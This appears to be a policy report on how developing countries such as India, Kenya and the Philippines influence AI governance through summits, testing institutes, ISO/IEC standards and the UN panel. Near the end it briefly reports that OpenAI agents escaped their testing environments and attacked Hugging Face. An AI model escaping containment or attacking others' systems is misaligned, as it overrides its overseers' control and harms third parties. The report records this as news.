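The United States, the biggest buyer of outsourced office work, and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris text, which offered more on jobs than any other summit text. DW (2025) reported that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that excessive regulation would deter innovation. The Philippines, whose dependence on outsourced office work is the best documented among the eight countries, isn't on the list of signatories either.

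Officials had settled the wording of the summit statement before the leaders arrived. On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, EU governments received the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) and were told that this text would be adopted with a small change to the title. A country that wanted to influence the summit had to do so in the preceding months, for example through the preparatory groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of the governance group, describes seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations.

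Abhishek Singh was a senior official in India's technology ministry, so India was helping to run the discussion a year before it hosted its own summit. He and his French counterpart, Henri Verdier, concluded that AI governance should anticipate social consequences, including those for the future of work. They also reported that talks on making different countries' standards compatible were inconclusive. The group compiled a review of existing governance initiatives but did not publish it, because the review relied on organisations' own reports, which the group felt it had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check.

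### What hosting gave India

In February 2026 India became the first developing country to host a summit, and it changed the subject. It organised the programme around seven themes:

- human capital
- access for social empowerment
- trustworthiness
- energy efficiency
- science
- wider access to AI resources such as computing power
- economic growth and social good

Trustworthiness is the only theme obviously connected to the original purpose of the summit series. India set up working groups and expert groups, and accredited events that other organisations held before the summit. The summit was also open to the public.

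India led the drafting too. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the draft that EU governments received on 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met. It matches the final declaration except for corrections to the language and placeholders for the number of countries and the names of the signatories. The draft is labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier version. Other governments may well have obtained changes to that version, but concerns first raised in New Delhi came too late to change the text.

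The declaration's paragraph on human capital covers AI literacy, vocational training and the training of public officials. The signatories "take note of" some voluntary principles for retraining workers and a playbook on developing an AI workforce. The full text doesn't contain the words "job" or "employment" (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). It has nothing on outsourcing, support for people who lose their work, or who should pay for retraining. The declaration is weaker on jobs than the Paris summit's statement, even though India, the host, sells more outsourced office work than any other country.

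India had the power to ask for more, and it isn't obvious why it didn't. The government may share the interest of India's large IT firms in adopting AI quickly. Investors also pledged more than $200 billion that week, and India joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains. The government might well have wanted to avoid a public argument about the jobs its investors' products could replace. The need for American support could also explain the thin text, given what had happened in Paris. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the public documents don't show which are.

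The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, giving India the American support it may have wanted. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reported that the signatories included the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, and that the organisers claimed the world had accepted Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision of AI. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 signatories, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Neither Pakistan nor South Africa had signed at that point.

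The organisers have a reasonable case. The process had grown from 28 countries to three times as many, and the two countries that build most frontier AI had signed a text in which a developing country set the priorities. The summit's agenda centred on access to computing power and skills, which the UN AI Advisory Body had found seldom reached the agendas of major initiatives. Even critics such as Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge, in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, that many people welcomed the declaration's emphasis on sovereignty and wider access to AI.

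But the declaration required almost nothing of the governments that signed it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. For example, the signatories recognise that access to AI should be more affordable and take note of a voluntary charter on the subject. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* points out that they left open how to fill the gaps in infrastructure, computing power and money that keep AI out of reach. It also finds that the summit produced no new coalition of governments, whereas Paris had produced one on AI's environmental effects, with India and Kenya among its members. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) similarly concluded that the week was big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

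### Few African leaders, and less about frontier safety

Some critics doubt that the New Delhi summit gave a voice to the countries it was meant to represent. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, reports that only two African heads of state came, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. African researchers, companies and campaigners had mostly marginal roles. Nalwoga also counts only 11 African signatories and suspects either that the organisers consulted African governments too little or that the agenda didn't match their priorities.

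The embassy's list has 12 African countries, more than at any earlier summit. Bletchley had three (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), as did the ministers' meeting in Seoul, and Paris had seven. African countries made up 11 percent of signatories at Bletchley, 12 percent in Paris and 13 percent in New Delhi, compared with 28 percent of the UN's member states. The number of African signatories therefore grew mostly because more countries signed overall. Nalwoga's suspicion also gets some support from the fact that Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, signed in Paris but not in New Delhi.

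Attendance and signatures may understate African influence, because Rwanda co-chaired the working group on human capital, the one closest to the question of jobs. Co-chairing is a better position than attending the closing ceremony, and Rwanda held it with a much smaller outsourcing industry than most of the eight countries. How Rwanda used the position is harder to establish, since the section on human capital is no more specific than the others.

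Hickok and colleagues make a different complaint, which is more about researchers and civil society than governments. India gave these groups more room than earlier hosts had. They held sessions on the main programme, and Hickok and colleagues ran an event for more than 400 people. Yet these discussions had little connection with the decisions, and the organisers excluded civil society entirely on the day Modi spoke. India had granted access on its own terms and could withdraw it. Such access probably matters more to a union of call-centre workers in Manila or an association of data labellers in Nairobi than their government's signature, since neither government is bound to raise their concerns.

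The other main criticism is that the summits came to pay less attention to frontier safety, and their texts support this. The word "frontier" appears throughout the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, but not in the Paris statement or the New Delhi Declaration. The New Delhi text doesn't contain the word "safety" either. Its section on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text includes the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose before the Paris summit.

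Whether the shift away from frontier safety is a loss for exposed countries depends partly on what they would have gained from the older agenda. Research ICT Africa argues that global safety talks tend to concentrate on frontier risks and neglect harms already happening in poorer countries, such as hate campaigns, discrimination and damage to elections. That is a fair criticism of Bletchley. But these countries also run their banks, hospitals and call centres on models that other countries build, and they have few means of checking them, so they have at least as much reason as anyone to want developers to accept outside tests. The agenda that replaced frontier safety focused on access to AI rather than job losses, and neither agenda offered much to call-centre workers.

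Some of the work moved out of the declarations, so it's also possible to overstate the decline. In New Delhi, companies and governments committed to developing tests for languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Such tests could reveal failures that an English-language test would miss. They could also help developers automate services in those languages, though this matters less for export call centres, where many customers speak English. A separate body that came out of the Seoul summit does most of the technical work on testing.

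### The network of testing institutes

The American government's testing centre founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator. Dropping "safety" fits the pattern of the summits, although the network has continued its work on testing.

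The group has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was still the only African member in July 2026, according to a list in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. It is also the only one of the eight countries that belongs to the group, and the only member that had not signed the statement of intent in Seoul. Germany and Italy signed the statement but are not on the list, and neither is India, which worked on two summits. Kenya's membership shows that a country can join a small technical group at its launch without having signed the text that proposed it.

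Members don't test models by vote, and the network has no power to order a test. Its main product is agreement on method. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, the American standards agency presented an early version of this, a list of practices for automated tests and of questions still open. In July 2026 the members completed their first full guide, which is meant for independent evaluators. It covers four stages:

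1. Decide what the test is for, and choose suitable tasks.
2. Keep the settings and the scoring the same, so that results for different models are comparable.
3. Work on getting the model to perform at its best, a process called elicitation.
4. Keep records of each run and look for faults in the test itself.

In the third stage, a model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. If the tester stops too early, the result will understate the model's ability, and a government that relies on it will underestimate the risk.

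This applies to office work as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a labour ministry wants to know whether a model could take over billing calls. It tests the model with a bare question, finds that it resolves 40 calls in 100, and concludes that the jobs are fairly safe. A client's engineers then connect the same model to the customer records and let it check its own answers, and it resolves 80. The ministry tested only the model, while the client would be buying a system built around it. Singapore's institute wrote a paper for the network on this difference. France's institute wrote one on what to do with limited money and staff, and recommended that evaluators begin by asking what decision a test will inform, and for whom.

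A member could use these methods to test models on the tasks its own workers sell, but the network has so far had other priorities. At its launch, the members gave priority to the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models and risk assessments for advanced systems, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The next guides are meant to focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. That could be useful for outsourcing, because agents are the systems most likely to take over a clerk's whole workflow.

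A member's ability to test models on its own depends on its staff, its computing power and what developers let it see. The Seoul statement said participants might share data, technical resources and information about models "as appropriate", but it gave nobody a right to examine a model before release. An institute without special access can still test publicly sold models. That may be enough to study customer service, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release a model. Britain and the United States have large developers or well-funded institutes within their borders. Kenya has neither to the same degree. The three discussion papers that AISI describes came from the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France.

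Kenya still gains more from membership than from signing another statement, because it can comment on a method before the other members adopt it, and evaluators elsewhere may follow that method. Kenya's envoy, Ambassador Thigo, said at the launch that the network would help to share knowledge and avoid fragmented rules. A sensible test of Kenya's influence would be whether it gets a later guide to cover African languages or the kind of data work that Kenyans do for AI developers.

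### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' second lasting product is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science. Britain commissioned it at Bletchley from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, to give governments a common understanding of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, where ministers agreed to support further editions, and the first full report followed in January 2025.

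Governments choose the report's advisers. In 2024 the British government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* described the expert panel as made up of representatives from Britain, South Korea "and other leading AI nations". For the 2025 edition, 30 countries nominated members, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 30 were the countries that had been at Bletchley or joined the ministers in Seoul, so India, Kenya and the Philippines each had a nominee, and the other five countries did not. The advisers comment on drafts, while Bengio and the writing team decide what goes in.

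The report is the only place in the series where job losses get serious treatment. It lists labour market disruption among the broader risks of general-purpose AI. It finds that AI could automate a very wide range of tasks and that many people could lose their current jobs, and notes that economists disagree about how far new jobs would make up for this. These findings are close to the evidence on exposure described earlier. The report is useful to a Philippine negotiator who wants to cite a scientific review that American and Chinese experts both worked on. But it makes no policy recommendations, and the New Delhi Declaration shows how easily a summit can leave out its findings.

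### How far each of the eight countries got

The table gives the highest level of voice that the public record supports for each country. These are minimum levels, because little of the work in preparatory groups is publicly documented.

| Country | Texts signed | Highest level of voice |
|---|---|---|
| India | Bletchley, Seoul (ministers), Paris, New Delhi | Set the agenda and led the drafting |
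| Kenya | Bletchley, Seoul (ministers), Paris, New Delhi | Signed at the summits; can help to draft in the testing network |
| Philippines | Bletchley, Seoul (ministers), New Delhi | Signed; nominated an adviser to the safety report |
| South Africa | Paris | Signed |
| Egypt | New Delhi | Signed; sent a minister |
| Bangladesh | New Delhi, after the summit | Signed a finished text |
| Costa Rica | New Delhi, after the summit | Signed a finished text |
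| Pakistan | None | No signature |

No country reached the fourth level, a vote or veto, because the summits offer neither. A country that objects can only refuse to sign. When the United States refused in Paris, the others went ahead without it. But some countries' refusals matter more than others'. The American and British refusals made news around the world and hurt the standing of the Paris statement, while hardly anyone remarked on the Philippines' absence from the list of signatories. A host that wants a successful summit will therefore draft the statement with the United States in mind, and has much less reason to worry about the Philippines or Pakistan.

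The ranking also does not match exposure. South Africa and Costa Rica compete for the same contracts as the Philippines and have signed one text each. India's position probably reflects its size, technology industry and diplomatic ambitions more than the risk to its young programmers. Kenya comes second despite its low exposure score.

### What is settled about Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the safe and responsible use of AI, so safety is back in the official programme. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN physics laboratory, is in charge of preparations. The government expects the main event to cost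 about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda or the outcome, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The United Arab Emirates is due to host the summit in 2028, the Swiss president said in New Delhi (Swissinfo, 2026), although Hickok and colleagues still regarded this as unconfirmed in March. They worry that the move back to a rich country will take away some of the attention poorer countries gained in India, since no permanent office exists to carry an agenda from one host to the next or to check whether anyone kept the promises made at the last summit.

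Swiss officials seem aware of this. In July 2026 the minister responsible, Albert Rösti, said Switzerland wanted developing countries' participation in AI to be one of the subjects in Geneva (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). Neither of the two official priorities mentions jobs, but "prosperity for all" could easily cover them. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part in Road to Geneva, a series of preparatory events and consultations. Going by Paris and New Delhi, the summit text will be nearly final by early June, so a government that wants a sentence on outsourced work will have to propose it during those consultations.

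## Technical standards for AI

An American phone company choosing a call centre in the Philippines may well ask for a certificate that the centre manages its AI properly, but is unlikely to ask whether the country signed the New Delhi Declaration. Such certificates are based on technical standards, which are published descriptions of an agreed way to do something. Committees of national standards bodies write many of the international standards. Unlike the summits, these committees hold votes, and all eight countries can take part in the main ones.

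### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. It applies both to organisations that build AI systems and to those that only use them. A firm that follows it has to make someone responsible for its AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the firm. The standard follows the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, which ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) describes as one of ISO and IEC's top sellers.

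ISO/IEC 42001 is not legally binding by itself, but buyers can require suppliers to be certified to it. Suppose a bank in Chicago wants to outsource its billing disputes and has five bidders. It can't easily inspect how each of them uses AI, so it makes certification a condition of bidding and rejects uncertified firms without considering their prices. Certification could also become a legal duty, and UNCTAD has suggested moving from voluntary to mandatory reporting once countries share standards for AI.

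Governments can also refer to standards in law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, as ISO/IEC (2026) point out in their procedural rules. That agreement covers goods, so standards are more likely to affect a call centre through its contract with a client. The EU's AI Act gives standards a more direct legal effect. If a company follows European standards that the European Commission has accepted for the purpose, the law presumes that it meets the matching requirements. The Act can also apply to firms abroad when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. An Egyptian firm that sorts job applications with AI for a German client might therefore need to know the European standards well.

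### From proposal to published standard

A joint ISO and IEC committee, JTC 1/SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and is responsible for the two organisations' AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the Bureau of Philippine Standards. Each body chooses whether to be a participating member or an observer. Participating members must vote in all the committee's formal ballots and can nominate experts to write drafts. Observers receive the documents, comment and attend meetings, but they have no vote on new proposals. A participating member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks. It can ask to become a participating member again after a year.

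Since 5 October 2026 ISO and IEC have worked under a single set of rules, which ISO (2026) announced in May. A proposal now goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A ballot on starting the project, normally 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members voting; in a large committee, five of the supporters must also nominate experts |
| Preparation | Experts write a working draft | The experts, by consensus |
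| Committee | Members comment on the draft, normally for eight weeks | The chair, who judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry | A 12-week vote | All national bodies |
| Approval | A six-week vote on the final text, unless the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes | All national bodies |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | No further vote |

ISO/IEC 42001 took about four years under the older rules. According to the committee history kept by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, and approved a study of the need for it in April 2020 and a project plan that October. ChatGPT was released before the experts had finished. Under the current rules, a project is cancelled if it hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, which is still a long time in AI.

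A country that waits for the final vote on an ISO or IEC standard has missed most of its chances to influence it. The two bodies allow no technical changes at that stage and hold comments for the next revision. By then, the experts who wrote the working draft have settled the terms, the scope and most of the requirements. Before the enquiry vote, even a determined objector cannot veto the draft, because the committee's leaders decide whether its opposition is serious enough to prevent consensus.

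### How many objections stop a draft

A draft passes the enquiry and approval stages only if, at each stage, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count towards either total.

Suppose SC 42 has 40 participating members, including Egypt, India and the Philippines. Four abstain and 36 vote. The other five of the eight countries also vote, which makes 41 votes in all. All eight countries dislike the draft.

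| Who objects | For | Against | Share against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight countries | 33 | 8 | 19.5% | Passes |
| The eight and two other participating members | 31 | 10 | 24.4% | Passes |
| The eight and three other participating members | 30 | 11 | 26.8% | Fails |

It takes 11 objections to block this draft, so the eight countries would need three allies. The draft would then fail even though 30 of the 36 participating members that voted, or 83 percent, support it. Under the test for participating members alone, 13 of them would have to object to block it. If turnout rose by 20 national bodies, all voting in favour, there would be 61 votes and it would take 16 objections to block the draft.

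Blocking a draft may only delay it, since the committee can revise the text and hold another vote. A vote against a draft also counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a national body that objected because a standard would help clients automate call centre jobs would probably have to find a technical fault as well.

### Where the eight countries stand

ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers in SC 42 in December 2020. By September 2024 there were 25 observers and either 40 or 45 participating members; ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) gives both figures. More than a third of the national bodies came from developing countries. The second column below is based on a list of 39 participating members from about 2024. A country marked "not participating" may have been an observer or had no status in the committee, and may have changed status since.

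| Country | Status in SC 42, about 2024 | Documented role in leading or drafting |
|---|---|---|
| India | Participating | Editors of two projects |
| Egypt | Participating | None found |
| Philippines | Participating | None found |
| South Africa | Not participating | Co-leads a joint group on language processing |
| Kenya | Not participating, though on a list from January 2024 | None found |
| Pakistan | Not participating | None found |
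| Bangladesh | Not participating | None found |
| Costa Rica | Not participating | None found |

India has the best claim to real influence. Gautam Banerjee edited a standard on managing big data analytics, which ISO and IEC published in 2022. In April 2024 the committee backed another Indian, Srinivas Poosarla, as editor of a preliminary project on removing personal identities from training data (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). An editor must follow the group's instructions, but drafting the wording on disputed points is still useful. India's standards body also runs the secretariat of the sister committee on software engineering, which shares a group with SC 42 on testing AI systems.

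South Africa gained its role indirectly, through ISO's committee on language and terminology, which works with SC 42 on language. That committee appointed Avashlin Moodley co-convenor of the language group. The post is useful for a country that sells call-centre work, because automated call centres rely on language processing.

These are exceptions. In November 2024, only one of the 13 working-group convenors, Moodley, came from any of the eight countries. The five main groups had convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. SC 42's chair is an American whose term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO, and the American standards body provides the secretariat. Chairs and convenors are supposed to set national interests aside, but they still organise the discussion and judge when it has gone on long enough.

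Attendance at the parent committee supports the same conclusion. A list by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) that appears to record attendance at the committee's May 2026 meeting in São Paulo includes 25 participating members. India and South Africa are on it, but the other six countries are not.

### Who pays for the experts

SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, had more than 800 experts in 2024 and 44 projects under way. An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC rules counts national bodies' spending, travel and the value of experts' time as part of the cost of a standard. Large technology companies can treat their experts' time as a business expense. The American committee that prepares positions for SC 42 includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. UNCTAD says more broadly that only large companies can afford to press their views in many AI industry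 bodies at once.

A call-centre company in Manila has much less reason to lend a specialist to a committee for three years, because it would pay the whole salary while every competitor could use the resulting standard. A trade association or ministry could sensibly pay instead, but the country would still need suitable specialists, who are expensive and can easily find work with foreign developers. The specialists don't need to be engineers. Someone who knows how a client's quality checks work could improve a standard on oversight, though perhaps not one on the robustness of neural networks.

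Some barriers to participation are now lower. About half of the roughly 250 people at SC 42's main meetings join online, which matters because the in-person meetings up to mid-2024 were in China, the United States, Ireland, Japan, Germany, Austria and South Korea. The committee's public workshops are free, and it has considered a handbook on ISO/IEC 42001 for small firms. Under the new rules described in a presentation by the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026), a vacant convenorship requires an open call for candidates of at least six weeks, and a ballot if there is more than one candidate. ISO also sponsors travel and pairs newer members with experienced ones.

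These measures help people who already have time to take part. Joining online removes the need to fly to Dublin, but experts still have to spend weeks reading and drafting between meetings. An open call is of little use to a country with no candidate. Paying one or two experts a salary for the length of a project would probably help the Philippines more than another workshop.

Workers have even less access. The European Trade Union Confederation has a formal liaison with SC 42 that lets it propose projects and nominate experts but not vote, which gives it more rights in drafting than an observing country. ISO's list of liaison organisations includes no union federation from Asia, Africa or Latin America. A union of Nairobi data workers would have to raise a concern through Kenya's national standards body or persuade European unions to raise it.

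### The ITU and the European committees

The ITU works differently because its members are states, including all eight countries. Companies can join the technical work, but governments have the final say on standards with regulatory or policy consequences. Under the traditional procedure, such a standard passes only if no government at the deciding meeting opposes it. Bangladesh alone could therefore block one at that meeting, which it could not do in SC 42.

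This is a real veto, but over texts that matter less for this purpose. The ITU's standards are voluntary too, and its AI work leans towards telecommunications networks and multimedia. A bank choosing a call centre is more likely to want an ISO certificate. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) lists AI standards as part of the event's mission and reports more than 11,000 delegates from 170 countries. That figure measures attendance at a summit in Geneva, not participation in drafting standards, which can take two years.

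European AI standards have more legal force, but outsiders have hardly any part in writing them. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC assigned the standards supporting the AI Act to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose members are European national bodies. None of the eight countries is a member or has a vote. An Indian IT company with a German office could try to join Germany's delegation, but India's standards body has no such route.

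The eight countries can reach JTC 21 indirectly through SC 42. An agreement between ISO and CEN allows them to develop standards jointly, and SC 42 has sent a representative to JTC 21 since 2021. If JTC 21 adopts an international text, the countries that helped write it have influenced European practice, but if it writes its own, exporters have to follow that instead. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) raises the broader concern that European rules influence poorer countries, whose needs and capacity to enforce rules may be quite different.

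### Standards for frontier models and automation

These standards barely address whether a company may release a frontier model. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a frontier developer in much the same way as to a payroll firm with 50 employees. It requires a process for judging risks, but the organisation sets its own criteria, so a developer could be certified and still release a model that many governments thought too dangerous. SC 42's standards on the control of automated systems and the robustness of neural networks are closer to the concerns of frontier safety, but they don't limit a model's capabilities. The government testing institutes deal with frontier models more directly, and the EU relies mainly on a separate code of practice for the largest ones. Okolo and Raji argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards because everyone else has to build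 on what they produce.

Standards are more likely to speed up automation than to slow it down. SC 42's 2024 plan presents faster adoption as one of the benefits of its approach, and a cautious bank would plausibly hand more calls to AI once it had an accepted way to check its supplier. The plan also counts some of the committee's technical work towards the UN goal of decent work and economic growth, on the grounds that it helps industry put AI into use. It is not obvious how this contributes to decent work for call-centre agents.

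A standard on human oversight could preserve some of this work for people. If clients had to have a person review every insurance claim that an AI system rejects, workers in Cebu or Cairo could do some of the reviewing. SC 42 agreed in 2023 to hold a ballot on guidance for human oversight. As participating members, Egypt, India and the Philippines could nominate people to work on texts like this, and arguments about when a reviewer needs to step in would easily count as technical.

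## The United Nations panel, dialogue and Security Council

The United Nations is the easiest place for an exposed country to be heard on AI, because a government doesn't need engineers or an invitation to speak there. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September 2026 the Security Council, the only UN body whose decisions can bind every member state, held its first meeting on the safety of frontier AI.

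### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue together in resolution 79/325. The terms below come from the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Neither body may deal with military AI.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving for three years in a personal capacity | All governments, plus companies, researchers and civil society |
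| What it does | Assesses existing research and briefs the Assembly up to twice a year | Meets for up to two days a year, in Geneva or New York |
| What it produces | One "non-prescriptive" report a year, and shorter briefs | A summary written by two co-chairs |
| What it cannot do | Recommend policies or demand data | Make or enforce rules |

The panel can therefore report that young clerks have lost their jobs because of AI, but it can't tell governments to pay for retraining. It also has no right to ask a call-centre company whom it hired, or an AI developer what its next model can do.

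The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics, including safety, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source software. Jobs are not listed as a topic, though they would fit under the one on AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications".

The second Dialogue, in 2027, has a more ambitious task than the first. Its co-chairs must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised to set up both the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the two bodies continue. Both are funded from the UN's existing budget, and travel support for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary donations.

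Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiations on the resolution, a much stronger position for Costa Rica than it had at the AI summits. But a country in that role has to find wording that everyone can accept, so it can't simply write in its own demands. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

Iraq then spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that includes all eight in this report. Its delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up on capacity-building or meaningful participation, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Developing countries seem to have wanted more than they got.

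### Choosing the 40 experts

The UN accepted applications for the panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments could nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General, António Guterres, drew up the final list. He had to balance expertise, region and gender, and could choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer.

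The General Assembly voted on the list in February 2026 at the request of the United States and approved it by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Each of the eight countries therefore either voted in favour or did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

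Small countries had real votes on the list of experts, and the United States was outvoted. But countries could only accept or reject the list as a whole. Ukraine objected to the Russian expert, who works for the state-owned Sberbank, but could not vote against him alone.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one national each from the Philippines, India, Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa, and none from Bangladesh, Kenya or Costa Rica. Eight of the 40 members (20 percent) are African, compared with 13 percent of the signatories in New Delhi. Nationality is only a rough guide to whose experience the panel draws on, since the Egyptian member teaches in Zurich and the Ethiopian member runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Other members work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. None of the published biographies mentions labour economics. The member with the closest background is a Singaporean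 AI developer who was once chief economist of GIC, his country's sovereign wealth fund.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution reserves one of the two posts for someone from a developing country. Ressa is best known for her work on press freedom and disinformation, and she doesn't represent the Philippine government. But as co-chair she can influence what the panel studies next, and she probably already understands why call centres matter to the Philippines.

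### The panel's findings on work

The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue began, and will publish a comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) concludes that research does not yet give a clear picture of AI's effects on labour markets.

The panel compares findings from the United States and Denmark. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers. In Denmark, researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. It may be right, but institutions may not explain the whole difference, because the American figure covers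 only young workers. The argument is also of limited use to a country that exports office work, because its foreign clients operate under other institutions.

The panel's more hopeful evidence is that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs of a kind that did not exist in 1940. Those new jobs appeared in the same country as the old ones. A country that depends on work outsourced from abroad can't count on that, because AI could remove work in Manila and create it in Texas.

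Forecasts of the wider economic effects vary widely. Cautious economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years, while others expect GDP to be 5 to 7 percent higher. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold, but wages fall sharply and workers' share of national income drops from around 60 percent towards zero. The panel notes that a shift of income from workers to a few firms and countries would cause problems for governments that rely on taxing labour. The problems would be worse for the Philippines if the firms that gained were abroad, because its government would find them harder to tax.

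The panel admits that most of the evidence comes from the United States, Europe and large firms, and may be a poor basis for policy in the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Its economic chapter doesn't discuss countries that sell office work abroad. But it does call for better national statistics, including on trade, and for AI developers to give statisticians more access to data. It also calls for more research on the AI supply chain, including data annotation, which many young Kenyans do.

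The panel plans further briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety, space and financial markets. Work isn't on the list, but the list is open, and the panel has said it will take on tasks that member states set. One of the eight could ask for a brief on outsourced services, which would take it very little effort. The panel can also work fast. By the time the General Assembly opened in September, it had published a brief on the OpenAI agents that escaped their testing environments and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

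### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a higher count of more than 170 countries. By these counts, roughly 20 to 30 member states were absent, including the United States. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the US absence an important political signal.

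Before the dialogue, starting in January, the co-chairs held regional, thematic and online consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta report that over half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of participant. The co-chairs also invited governments and others to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

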